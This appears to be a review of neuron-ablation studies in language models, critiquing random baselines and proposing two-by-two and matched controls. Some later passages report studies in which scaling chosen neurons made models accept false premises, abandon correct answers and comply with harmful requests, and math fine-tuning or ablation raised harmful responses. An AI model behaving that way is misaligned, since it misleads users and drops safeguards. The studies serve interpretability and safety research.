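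They then zeroed the highest-scoring neuron, the top two, the top three and so on, until the model's perplexity on the passage was at least ten times its original value. The neurons zeroed by that point are the "critical" set.

This search goes down a single ranked list, so it finds the shortest run of top-ranked neurons whose removal damages the model. A smaller damaging set may exist lower in the ranking, and some neurons in the chosen set may be unnecessary. For two small models, the researchers removed every subset of the four critical neurons and confirmed that the collapse required removing all four.

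The search found critical sets of 3 to 45 neurons in 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how five of these models performed on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | $6.25 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1,480,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
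| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The perplexity rise of "up to 20 orders of magnitude" occurred in Gemma-7B, although the paper's abstract attributes it to a 72-billion-parameter model, whose perplexity rose about 2,200-fold. Once a model's predictions are useless, a further rise in perplexity doesn't mean that the model has lost more abilities. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 128,000, so a value far above that means the model is confidently wrong.

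The size of a critical set also depends on how collapse is defined. When the threshold was a hundredfold rise in perplexity instead of a tenfold one, the search found no critical set among the top 1,000 neurons of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In Gemma-7B, the same three neurons formed the critical set at every threshold the researchers tried.

Performance usually fell suddenly. When asked for the capital of France, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron removed, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three. With their critical neurons removed, this model and two others of about the same size scored zero on all seven benchmarks.

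Some of those benchmarks were scored very leniently. The coding test counted any answer that contained code as correct, whether or not the code worked, and the factual test did the same for any answer that shared a word with the correct one. Scores of zero therefore indicate that the models no longer produced usable text. The two Llama-based models answered simple questions with strings of backslashes, and the Qwen model produced garbled symbols.

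The critical neurons seem to acquire their role before fine-tuning. When the seven neurons identified as critical in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were removed from the base model, Llama-3-70B, its perplexity rose from 4.35 to about 33 million.

### Where the random sets came from

Qin and colleagues compared their method with random selection in three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, removing up to 1,000 neurons and averaging the random results over ten trials. Removing random neurons raised perplexity gradually, and far less than removing the critical sets did. They don't say which part of the model they sampled from or how much the ten trials varied. If they sampled from all of the roughly 1.1 billion units they count, a set of 1,000 had about one chance in 370,000 of including any of the three critical neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model. The random trials therefore show only the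 effect of removing typical neurons.

Their more detailed random controls cover three small models. In most current models, the MLP block has two input matrices, *up_proj* and *gate_proj*, and one output matrix, *down_proj*. The researchers report 100 random trials for each set size in up_proj, gate_proj and the attention blocks, but none in down_proj, where most of the critical neurons are. They therefore haven't shown how much damage removing random down_proj neurons would do.

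The attention results also raise doubts about the score itself. The next table compares the 1,000 highest-scoring attention neurons with 1,000 random ones.

| Model | Perplexity before | Top 1,000 removed | Random 1,000 removed (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 18.2 | 109.3 | 28.3 ± 14.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.9 | 24.4 | 28.2 ± 10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.5 | 14.8 | 14.1 ± 0.2 |

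In the one-billion-parameter Llama, removing the top-ranked neurons did slightly less harm than removing the average random set. Ranking by noise score can therefore identify neurons in down_proj whose removal is very damaging, but be no better than chance elsewhere in the same model.

The random results for gate_proj are probably an error. They match the results for top-ranked MLP neurons elsewhere in the paper to four decimal places, and they lack the standard deviations mentioned in the caption. One set of numbers seems to have been copied into the wrong table, which leaves no usable random baseline for gate_proj.

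### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues selected neurons by how active they are across different tasks. They gave a model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual problems, and averaged the absolute activation of every neuron over the tokens the model generated. Within each matrix of each layer, they kept only the neurons that were among the most active for all four prompts. They removed a growing share of the resulting ranked list and tested the model on four benchmarks, one for each kind of task. They call the neurons whose removal makes the model collapse "keystone neurons".

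All 19 models tested scored zero on all four benchmarks when their keystone neurons were removed. The number of keystone neurons ranged from 22 in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. It also varied between versions of the same model. Mixtral-8x7B had 151 before instruction tuning and 6,400 after.

The zero scores are partly a result of the procedure. The researchers used the four benchmarks to decide how many neurons to remove, so scores on those benchmarks aren't an independent test of the chosen set. They did no comparable search for the random sets. The experiment still shows that removing a small set of highly active neurons can disable a model. Sets found with different prompts overlapped, so it is unlikely that the search merely exploited quirks of one group of questions.

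Ji and colleagues ran more controls than most studies of this kind. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the keystone set has 90 neurons. Math500 tests competition mathematics, and C4 is a collection of web text.

| Neurons removed | MMLU | Math500 | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 0.496 | 11.78 |
| 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 522 |
| 90 random | 0.706 | 0.486 | 11.83 |
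| 90 random, all from one type of matrix | 0.702 to 0.718 | 0.450 to 0.498 | not reported |
| 90 with large weight norms | 0.676 | 0.295 | 13.60 |
| 14,272 random (1%) | 0.497 | 0.130 | 19.02 |
| 43,136 random (3%) | 0.214 | 0 | 142 |
| 71,936 random (5%) | 0.186 | 0 | 447 |
| 144,064 random (10%) | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |

Removing random neurons from one type of matrix at a time tests whether any type is fragile as a whole. No type was fragile in Llama, but removing random neurons from the attention key matrices of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cut its Math500 score from 0.748 to 0.628.

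Removing neurons with large weight norms did much more damage than removing random ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reduced the MMLU score from 0.757 to 0.452 and the Math500 score to 0.108. Random neurons are therefore too weak a baseline for judging how special the keystone neurons are. None of the controls uses random neurons matched to the keystone set by activation size, the property the researchers used to select that set.

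Ji and colleagues conclude that random removal must approach 10% of all neurons to cause a similar collapse. That is true if every benchmark has to reach zero, but Math500 and the coding test had already reached zero at 3%. Between 5% and 7%, C4 perplexity passed 522, the level caused by removing the keystone neurons. Depending on the measure, a comparable collapse takes roughly 480 to 1,600 times as many random neurons as keystone neurons.

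The set sizes in this sweep also show that the researchers spread the random draws evenly over the network. All ten sizes are exactly what results from taking the same fraction of neurons from six matrices in each of 32 layers and rounding down. In the smallest set, of 64 neurons, this rule gives two MLP neurons per layer and none from attention. Even spreading avoids draws that happen to take many neurons from one layer, but it may also make the results less variable than those of unrestricted random draws.

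### Controls that still disturb the keystone neurons

The researchers ran two further tests to check whether the collapse depends on setting activations to zero. In the first, they replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and matrix. Both tested models again scored zero on everything, and Llama's C4 perplexity rose to an average of 3,647, higher than with zeroing.

This test uses random neurons but still overwrites the keystone neurons, so it isn't a random-neuron baseline. A baseline would overwrite random neurons in the same way and leave the keystone neurons alone. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of the damage comes from putting unsuitable weights into the network, whichever neurons they overwrite.

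In the second test, Ji and colleagues fixed each keystone neuron's activation at its average over a whole response, or at its value on the first generated token. Llama still scored zero on all four benchmarks, whichever of the four prompts supplied the values. This suggests that the model depends on how these activations vary from token to token. The result is surprising because they also found that keystone neurons have large activations that vary relatively little, though small relative changes in a very large activation can still matter. They didn't fix random neurons at their averages for comparison.

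A training experiment also lacks a random-neuron comparison. Fine-tuning only the keystone neurons' weights on mathematics problems raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's Math500 score from 49.6% to 51.2%, while fine-tuning all weights lowered it to 31.4%. The researchers attribute the difference to the keystone neurons' role in the network. But training an equally small random set of neurons might also have avoided the drop, simply because fewer weights would change.

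### Results that don't fit a simple contrast

Random removal sometimes hurt performance. With 126 random neurons switched off, Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher on MMLU but fell from 0.942 to 0.638 on Math500. A single unlucky draw might explain the drop, and Ji and colleagues don't state how many draws they made for their main comparison.

The pattern across models makes an unlucky choice of neurons a less likely explanation. All seven Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-distilled models lost between 0.14 and 0.37 on Math500 after random removal, while none of the other 12 lost more than 0.06. Apart from one Qwen2.5 model, these seven had the highest Math500 scores before removal. Many models of this kind write out long solutions before answering, and small errors at each step could build up over a long solution without affecting a short answer. A baseline measured on MMLU alone would not have shown this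 damage.

Without its keystone neurons, Qwen3-8B scored zero on every benchmark, but its C4 perplexity rose only from 15.74 to 19.53, compared with 17.15 for the random set. Llama had nearly the same perplexity after losing 1% of its neurons at random and still answered half of the MMLU questions correctly. Removing the keystone neurons from Qwen3-8B evidently left most of its ability to predict ordinary text intact.

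Perplexity and benchmark accuracy can diverge because they test the model under different conditions. For perplexity, the model predicts each token of a human-written text and is always given the correct preceding tokens. On a benchmark, it has to continue from its own output, so an early mistake can make everything after it wrong. It also has to give its answer in a form that the scoring program recognises. Zero accuracy with nearly normal perplexity therefore suggests that the model is failing to produce answers properly.

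DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B showed the reverse. Its C4 perplexity rose from 69 to 501 when random neurons were removed and to 521 when keystone neurons were removed, which is nearly the same damage. But its MMLU score was still 0.458 after random removal and fell to zero after keystone removal. Reporting only one of the two measures can therefore hide a difference between random and keystone removal, or hide that the other measure shows none.

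### A model with four critical neurons and one with thousands

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* describes a similar search in two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7b and InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b. The researchers ranked neurons using pictures from ten categories, such as dogs, cars and trains. They then removed neurons until perplexity jumped at least tenfold in one step and the model's description no longer matched the picture.

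LLaVA collapsed after losing four neurons in down_proj, the same four for every category. InstructBLIP collapsed only after losing between 1,000 and 14,400. The paper calls even the larger numbers a tiny fraction, but it compares neurons with the model's seven billion parameters. 14,400 is about 11% of the roughly 131,000 outputs of the model's down_proj matrices.

InstructBLIP may be less robust than this result suggests, because it could contain a critical set of neurons as small as LLaVA's that the ranking failed to find. The researchers ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, but InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by the gradient.

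The study's random control appears only in two footnotes, which report that repeatedly removing the same number of random "non-critical" neurons had a negligible effect. The footnotes give neither the number of trials nor the scores. Excluding the critical neurons from the random sets makes almost no difference for LLaVA, because a random set of four would hardly ever include one. It can matter a great deal for InstructBLIP, because an unrestricted random set of 14,400 outputs would include about 1,600 of the 14,400 critical ones. Excluding them makes random removal look more harmless than it would with unrestricted sets.

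Critical neurons were also much harder to find in the parts of LLaVA that process images. The researchers had to remove 17% to 30% of the vision encoder before descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and perplexity rose no more than about fourfold. The removals damaged the model's image processing but left its language largely intact.

### Different units under one name

Ji and colleagues count 1,245,184 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, or 38,912 in each of its 32 layers. Each layer's count includes 14,336 units on each side of the MLP block and 10,240 in the attention matrices, so a hidden MLP neuron is counted twice, once for its input weights and once for its output weights. The 10% row of their random sweep implies a larger total of about 1.44 million, which would fit if they counted two of the attention matrices by columns for one total and by rows for the other.

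Qin and colleagues' rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama imply a total of about 226 million neurons, which is harder to explain. For the Llama-3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the implied totals are all about 165 times the number of projection-matrix outputs. They may have counted each output many times, perhaps at different token positions, but the paper doesn't describe doing so. If one counts each output once, five critical neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model are about four in a million instead of two in 100 million, which is still an extremely small share.

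A larger difference lies in what removal does. In the vision-language study, a down_proj neuron is one of the 4,096 numbers that the MLP block adds to the residual stream. It isn't a hidden neuron that contributes a whole vector $m_k v_k$. Zeroing output number $j$ removes

$$f_j = \sum_k m_k v_{kj}$$

which combines a small part of the contribution of every hidden neuron in the block. In LLaVA, each block has 11,008 of them. "Four neurons" can thus mean four places where thousands of hidden neurons add up their effects, and it is less surprising that the model depends on them. Qin and colleagues probably removed the same kind of unit, since they describe down_proj as the matrix that returns a block's result to the model's main vector.

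### What the critical neurons may be

Earlier work had found a few unusually influential numbers in language models. Qin and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2024) on massive activations, extremely large values that persist at fixed positions across many layers. They also cite Yu and colleagues (2025) on "super weights", single parameters in down_proj matrices that can severely damage a model when removed.

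The critical neurons resemble both in that most are in down_proj and near the beginning or end of the network, they hardly depend on the input text, and they persist through fine-tuning. In LLaVA, two of the four are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30 of 32. One possible explanation is that an early layer writes a very large value into the residual stream, later layers rely on it, and a layer near the end removes it.

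A large value could affect the whole network through normalisation. Before each block, the model divides the residual stream by its root-mean-square size. Suppose one of 4,096 entries is 1,000 and the others are about 1. The root mean square is then about 16, but it would be about 1 without the large entry. Removing that entry would therefore make every other input to the next block about 16 times larger. If the model collapsed for this reason, the collapse would reveal little about where the model stores its knowledge.

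Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons are not merely ones with unusually large activations, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That test rules out only rounding errors, since an activation can be enormous and still be computed accurately. They also removed the normalisation from one layer at a time in a small model, and the collapse still occurred. This is better evidence against an explanation based on any single normalisation step, but an effect that builds up over many layers could still explain the collapse.

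Ji and colleagues' newer results support parts of the massive-activation account, since keystone neurons have large and fairly steady activations. Replacing these activations with fixed averages doesn't work, which suggests that the neurons do more than supply a constant. This result doesn't rule out activations that are large only at a few token positions, because a constant would erase that pattern too. The keystone neurons are also spread more evenly over the layers of Llama than the critical neurons are, perhaps because Ji and colleagues selected the most active neurons within each matrix of each layer.

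The ranking method may explain another disagreement. Qin and colleagues found that removing up to 1,000 neurons by activation size only modestly damaged models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, whereas Ji and colleagues disabled an 8-billion-parameter model by removing 90 highly active neurons. One team ranked all neurons together, and the other first compared them within each matrix. Switching between these methods reversed the results in the image classifiers. But the two teams also used models of different sizes and different numbers of prompts, and neither tested both methods on one model.

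## Experiments that tie a set of neurons to one ability

Removing a set of neurons can damage an ability far more than removing random neurons does, even if the set has no special connection to that ability. For example, removing Ji and colleagues' keystone neurons disables the model in every area tested, but they would look like mathematics neurons if only mathematics were tested.

Testing a second ability helps, but one ability may decline more than the other because it is more fragile. When the same researchers removed a random 1% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's score fell by 74% on competition mathematics and by 30% on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. If an importance metric had selected those neurons, a researcher could easily have concluded that they were specific to mathematics.

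### Two sets and two abilities

A two-by-two test deals with both problems. Researchers choose one set of neurons for each of two abilities, remove the sets one at a time, and measure both abilities each time. With $D_A(S)$ for the harm to ability $A$ from removing set $S$, the sets are specific if

$$D_A(S_A) > D_A(S_B) \quad\text{and}\quad D_B(S_B) > D_B(S_A)$$

Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern in patients with different brain injuries and call it a double dissociation. Each inequality compares two sets of neurons on one test, so it doesn't matter if one test is more sensitive to damage than the other.

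General damage can't produce this pattern either. Suppose every removal does general damage, and more damage always means lower scores on both tests. If removing $S_A$ harms $A$ more than removing $S_B$ does, then removing $S_A$ must do more general damage, so it should also harm $B$ more, which contradicts the second inequality.

Two sets can pass the test even if removing each one also harms the other ability. If removing $S_A$ lowers the score on $A$ by 30 points and on $B$ by 20, while removing $S_B$ lowers them by 10 and 40, both inequalities hold. A random baseline is still useful for checking that each set does more harm than other sets of its size.

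Research on grammar shows that a large gap between chosen and random neurons can leave many questions open. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that affect whether the next word is a verb, noun, adjective or adverb. They gave the model unfinished sentences and estimated each MLP neuron's contribution to the prediction with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over several steps as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. For each sentence, they kept the top 5% of neurons in every layer. Then, for each part of speech, they picked the 100 neurons per layer that appeared most often in that top 5%.

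This left 6,623 neurons. A chi-squared test then removed those that appeared for each part of speech roughly in proportion to its share of the sentences. The remaining 5,228 neurons are 1.1% of the model's MLP neurons.

Switching off these neurons changed the predicted word's part of speech in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for random neurons.

| Part of speech | Changed, chosen neurons off | Changed, random neurons off |
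|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The random sets had the same number of neurons in each layer as the chosen set, so neither the number of neurons nor their layers can explain the gap. The chosen neurons' influence on the prediction might explain it, because the researchers had first selected neurons that strongly affect the next word, whatever its part of speech, and the chi-squared test then discarded only 21% of them. The 1,395 discarded neurons would have made a better comparison than random ones, since they were also influential but had no clear link to grammar.

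The measure doesn't separate grammar from other abilities, because a model that predicts badly for any reason will often replace a noun with some other kind of word. Saki Norouzi and colleagues had a list of neurons for each part of speech, so they could have removed only the verb neurons and counted the changes among nouns, but their figures appear to come from removing all 5,228 neurons together. The experiment therefore shows a large effect on the model's predictions, including their grammar, but not that the neurons are specific to grammar.

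### Harm to one language compared with others

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) defines a set of neurons as specific to a language if zeroing them harms that language relatively more than it harms others. To select neurons, the method traces each prediction backward through the network and divides the credit for it among the MLP neurons. For each language, it keeps the neurons whose share of the credit has high kurtosis, meaning that the share is usually ordinary but occasionally extreme.

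The experiment covered sets of neurons for English, Chinese and Vietnamese in the base version of Llama-2-7B, with a multiple-choice exam in each language. The table shows the drop in accuracy on each exam for these sets and for random sets of the same size.

| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.091 |
| Random, same size | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
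| Vietnamese set | 0.106 | 0.065 | 0.149 |
| Random, same size | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Chinese set | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.038 |
| Random, same size | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.012 |

The English and Vietnamese neuron sets can be compared on both languages' exams. On the Vietnamese exam, the Vietnamese set did clearly more harm than the English set, a difference of 52 questions out of 900. On the English exam, the English set did more harm by only 0.003, which is less than the standard error of either score. The Vietnamese set therefore looks at least partly specific to Vietnamese, but there is hardly any evidence that the English set is specific to English.

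Comparing the harm from one set across languages is less reliable, because the undamaged model starts at a different distance above chance on each exam. All three exams offer four answers per question, so guessing scores 0.25. The undamaged model scored 0.458 in English and 0.372 in Vietnamese. Damaging the English set lowered the English score by more than the Vietnamese score, but it removed about half of the model's margin above guessing in English and three-quarters of it in Vietnamese.

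The Chinese set failed the test because it did less harm to performance in Chinese than in either of the other languages, and less than random neurons did.

Le and Li summarise each result in a single score called LangSpec-F1. With $\Delta_\ell$ for the loss in the target language, $\Delta_{\max}$ for the largest loss in any other language and $S_\ell$ for the original score, it is the harmonic mean of two ratios:

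$$P = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \Delta_{\max}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell}$$

By this measure the Chinese set scored 0.078 and its random control 0.153, although the paper states that its sets beat random ones in every setting. General damage can also raise the score. A removal that reduced all three exam scores to zero would score 0.71 for English, higher than any set in the study, because $R$ would be 1 and $P$ would still be about a half. A set of keystone neurons could therefore be mistaken for a set of language neurons.

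The pattern changed again when Le and Li removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model and had GPT-4o grade its written answers from 1 to 10. English answers lost 2.04 points when the English set was removed and 0.07 when the Vietnamese set was removed. Vietnamese answers lost 3.77 and 2.07 points, respectively. Removing the English set did more harm in both languages, which is what general damage would produce.

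They also tried an older selection method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It records how often a neuron is active on text in each language and rescales these frequencies to add up to one. With $p_k$ for the rescaled frequency in language $k$, the score is the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Neurons with low entropy count as language-specific. Entropy is zero for a neuron active in only one language and about 1.79 for one equally active in six. Removing the language-specific neurons lowered none of the three exam scores by more than 0.012, so they respond selectively to a language but are not very important to the exams.

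### Separating culture from language

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used LAPE to find language neurons and the same calculation to find culture neurons. Their data came from 69 datasets of proverbs, survey answers, social norms, literature and other material from six cultures. They selected the 1% of MLP neurons with the lowest entropy, then zeroed the neurons for one culture at a time and measured perplexity on held-out text from all six.

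A study of culture neurons extends the two-by-two test to six sets of neurons and six abilities, one of each per culture. In all four models tested, removing a culture's neurons raised perplexity most on text from that culture and changed it little on the others. Removing random neurons had a negligible effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The random sets matched the average number of neurons per culture but, as far as the description shows, not their layers, and the culture neurons are mostly in upper layers. That weakness hardly affects the comparison between cultures, since removing neurons from a generally fragile layer would raise perplexity on all six.

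One of the four models was Llama-2-7B, where Le and Li found that removing LAPE neurons had almost no effect. The two results are compatible, because damage too small to change a multiple-choice score can still raise perplexity.

It is harder to tell whether the neurons are specific to a culture or to its language. Text about Persian culture is often in Persian, so removing Persian-language neurons would also raise perplexity on that text. Namazifard and Galke therefore excluded the language-specific neurons from each culture's set and called the rest "pure" culture neurons. These made up 56.7% of the culture neurons on average, and removing them from Llama-3.1-8B had about 76.3% of the effect of removing the full set.

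The subtraction depends on the 1% cutoff. A neuron just outside the cutoff for language counts as purely cultural, even if it is almost as selective for the language as the neurons inside. A more direct test would remove each set and measure perplexity on both ordinary Persian text and text about Persian culture. The main experiments used only the cultural collection, so they are better at distinguishing between cultures than at separating culture from language.

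### Neurons found with a classifier

The search for neurons behind hallucination, a model's production of plausible but false statements, began with a classifier. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, had each model answer trivia questions ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For every MLP neuron, they measured the length of its contribution relative to the length of the whole block's output:

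$$\frac{\lVert m_k v_k \rVert}{\lVert f \rVert}$$

They averaged this ratio over the tokens of the answer and trained a classifier to recognise false answers from these averages. A training penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights to exactly zero, so it relied on few neurons. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". There were between 0.01 and 0.35 H-Neurons per thousand neurons, and about nine in total in Llama-3.1-8B.

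As a control, the researchers trained classifiers on the same number of random neurons. The chosen neurons gave better results in 23 of 24 comparisons, covering six models and four question sets. For example, with Gemma-3-27B on trivia questions, accuracy was 83.6% using the chosen neurons and 65.2% using random ones. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where accuracy was 43.1% using the chosen neurons and 50.6% using random ones.

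Random neurons did well enough to suggest that information about hallucination is widespread in these networks. In Llama-3.3-70B, they identified false answers to trivia questions with 68.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This baseline doesn't test whether the neurons affect the answers.

To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They then measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed false information in a passage, abandoned a correct answer when challenged, or complied with a harmful request. All four rates generally rose with the factor, though not always steadily. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

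The paper reports no scaling of random neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change would follow from scaling any equally active set of neurons. The direction of the results is some evidence that scaling didn't simply damage the model, since a damaged model should do worse whether the scaling factor is too low or too high. But some of the measures may not distinguish damage from a change in compliance. The passage test counts how often the model picks the answer given in the passage, so a model that has become worse at reading would also seem less compliant.

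All four behaviors changed, so the neurons are not specific to hallucination. Over-compliance would explain why these behaviors change together, but so would a broader influence on how the model answers questions. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the neurons suppressed. This helps preserve trivia performance under suppression, but testing whether the neurons are specific to compliance would also require checking that an unrelated ability stays the same when they are amplified.

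In the grammar experiment, Saki Norouzi and colleagues compared removing their chosen neurons with removing random ones. They also trained classifiers on the chosen neurons but did not use random neurons as a control for this test. The classifiers predicted the next word's part of speech with 84% accuracy on average across the layers.

A probe's success doesn't predict the effect of removing the units it identifies. Hayne and colleagues (2022) found that probes pick out highly selective units whose removal has little effect. Morcos and colleagues also found a weak link between selectivity and importance in image classifiers.

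### A removal no worse than random

Disabling the chosen units sometimes does no more damage than disabling random ones, and the result can depend on which units the researchers count. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small 12-layer models, each on English and one of 15 other languages. They tested the models' English grammar on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

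They ranked units by how much more strongly the units responded to acceptable sentences than to unacceptable ones, then zeroed the top 5%. Removing the chosen attention and MLP units lowered accuracy by about 3%, while removing random ones, drawn with five different seeds, lowered it by less than 1%. They then did the same with hidden states, the 768 numbers that each layer passes to the next, and removing the chosen units lowered accuracy by practically the same amount as removing random ones.

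The researchers infer that removing hidden states disrupts the model in general instead of isolating its knowledge of grammar. This is plausible because each hidden state combines the outputs of many neurons, most of which may have little to do with grammar.

The null result disappeared when Issam and colleagues put the acceptable sentence, translated into the model's other language, before each English pair. Removing the hidden states chosen in this condition lowered accuracy by nearly 5%, more than removing attention and MLP units did. They attribute the change to self-repair, in which later layers make up for the removed units. With a translation present, the chosen units are mostly in the last layers, so few later layers remain to compensate.

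They didn't test this explanation directly. Removing random hidden states also did more damage with the translation present, so part of the increase isn't specific to the chosen units. If the random units were spread more evenly over the layers, the remaining gap could also be due to that difference in position.

Another comparison in the same study controls better for how the units were selected. Some units counted as grammatical both with and without the translation, and others only with it. With the translation present, removing the first group lowered accuracy more than twice as much as removing an equal number of units from the second. Both sets had passed the same selection test, so a high score on that test can't by itself explain the difference.

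The researchers also reasoned that a translation should help when its grammar resembles English and mislead when it doesn't. If attention units carry this influence, removing them should harm performance more in the languages closest to English, a pattern that doesn't follow from general damage. In the models introduced to English latest, grammatical distance from English had a correlation of −0.73 with the change in importance of attention units, and no significant correlation with that of MLP units. All these results come from BLiMP, so they don't show whether removing the units would spare abilities other than grammar.

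### Overlap between safety and mathematics

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which two abilities may share neurons, and finds that training models on mathematics problems often made them more likely to answer harmful requests. Training on grade-school problems with written-out solutions raised the misalignment rate, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful response, by an average of 4.96% across eight models. The rate hardly changed when the models were trained only to copy from the text of the problems, so exposure to mathematical text isn't the cause.

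Removing neurons that the researchers had labelled safety-critical raised misalignment by 13.26%, while removing random neurons lowered it by 2.19%. This difference in misalignment appears to support the label, but removing the safety-critical neurons also reduced performance in mathematics by 18.19%, compared with 7.32% for random neurons.

Yan and colleagues argue that safety and mathematical reasoning compete for the same neurons. The removal results are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with neurons that matter to almost everything the model does. Researchers could test which explanation is right by selecting a set of neurons for mathematics and completing the two-by-two test, or by measuring an ability that has little to do with safety or mathematics. The random results also show that the mathematics test is more fragile than the safety test, so comparing 13.26%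 with 18.19% directly is misleading.

The training experiments also provide evidence of an overlap, without damaging the models. The safety-critical neurons changed more than control neurons when the models learned mathematics. However, neurons that strongly influence many abilities might change more in any kind of training.

Apparent overlap can also come from how researchers remove neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that replacing activations with their mean instead of zero made neuron-level circuits look more specific and just as necessary. Some of the harm to other tasks therefore seems to have come from the zeros, which can be unusual inputs for the rest of the network, rather than from losing what the neurons contributed.

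### "Definitive causal proof"

A 2026 paper on refusal (a model declining a harmful request) reports that intervening on chosen neurons changes refusal much more than intervening on random neurons does. The paper calls this comparison "definitive causal proof" that the chosen neurons cause refusal.

This comparison establishes only one of the five claims about a set of neurons, which is that the set has an effect that the number of neurons changed can't explain. The word "causal" is justified for that claim.

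The comparison can't establish specificity, necessity, sufficiency or a stated mechanism. It doesn't rule out that the intervention harms other abilities just as much, and a partial drop in refusals wouldn't show that the model needs these neurons to refuse.

A larger drop in refusals than random neurons cause doesn't show that the model has become more compliant. Without their critical neurons, two of the Llama-based models answered every question with a string of backslashes, which is neither refusing nor complying.

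## Experiments with matched random controls

A random set that matches the chosen set only in its number of neurons is a weak baseline. Importance metrics tend to pick neurons that have larger weights or are more active than average, and often pick many from a few layers. Any of these differences could make removing the chosen neurons more harmful, regardless of what they do. Weight size alone can matter, since Ji and colleagues found that removing neurons with large weight norms did more harm than removing uniformly random ones.

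A matched control removes one such difference. If the chosen set still does more harm, that property can't be the whole reason.

### What each kind of matching rules out

| Property matched | Rival explanation removed | What the match can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The chosen neurons are in a fragile layer | An ability that depends on most of the layer |
| Module | One type of matrix is fragile | A role that only this module has |
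| Weight norm | Neurons with long output vectors change the residual stream more | Neurons that grew large in training because they matter |
| Activation size | Zeroing a very active neuron is a larger change | Neurons that matter because they are so active |
| Length of the total change | The chosen neurons' outputs add up, while random ones partly cancel | A joint effect that works through this addition |
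| General damage | The removal harms every ability alike | Harm to abilities that the general measure includes |

The first-order estimate of the harm from zeroing a neuron shows how matching works. That estimate is the activation times the slope of the loss, so for a chosen neuron $s$ and a random neuron $r$,

$$\frac{\text{harm}_s}{\text{harm}_r} \approx \frac{|m_s|}{|m_r|}\times\frac{|\partial L/\partial m_s|}{|\partial L/\partial m_r|}$$

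If the chosen neuron is ten times as active as a random control and their slopes are equal, removing it does ten times the harm. When the controls are matched by activation size, any remaining gap reflects the slopes, meaning that the network is more sensitive to the chosen neuron per unit of activation. If the controls were also matched by slope, the experiment could find a difference only where activation times slope fails to estimate the harm correctly.

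Over-matching occurs when the controls share the property that makes the chosen neurons important. Suppose a model collapses without a certain neuron because later layers depend on its enormous activation. Removing equally active neurons might do just as much harm, so the gap between the neuron and its matched controls could vanish even though the model still collapses without it. That would mean only that activation size is enough to explain the harm.

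Matching also requires similar neurons outside the chosen set. If that set consists of the 90 most active neurons in a network, no other neurons are equally active. Researchers then have to accept looser matches or account for activation size statistically. To do the latter, they can fit the relation between activation size and the harm caused by ablation across many neurons, then check whether ablating the chosen ones causes more harm than expected for their activation size.

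### How many random sets a test needs

A null distribution needs enough random sets to show how unusual the chosen set is. With $B$ random sets $R_1, \dots, R_B$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : D(R_b) \ge D(S)\}}{B+1}$$

where the count covers the random sets that do at least as much harm as the chosen set $S$. If $S$ were just another random set, each of the $B+1$ sets would be equally likely to do the most harm. The chance that $S$ comes first would then be $1/(B+1)$, and no result can give a smaller p-value than that.

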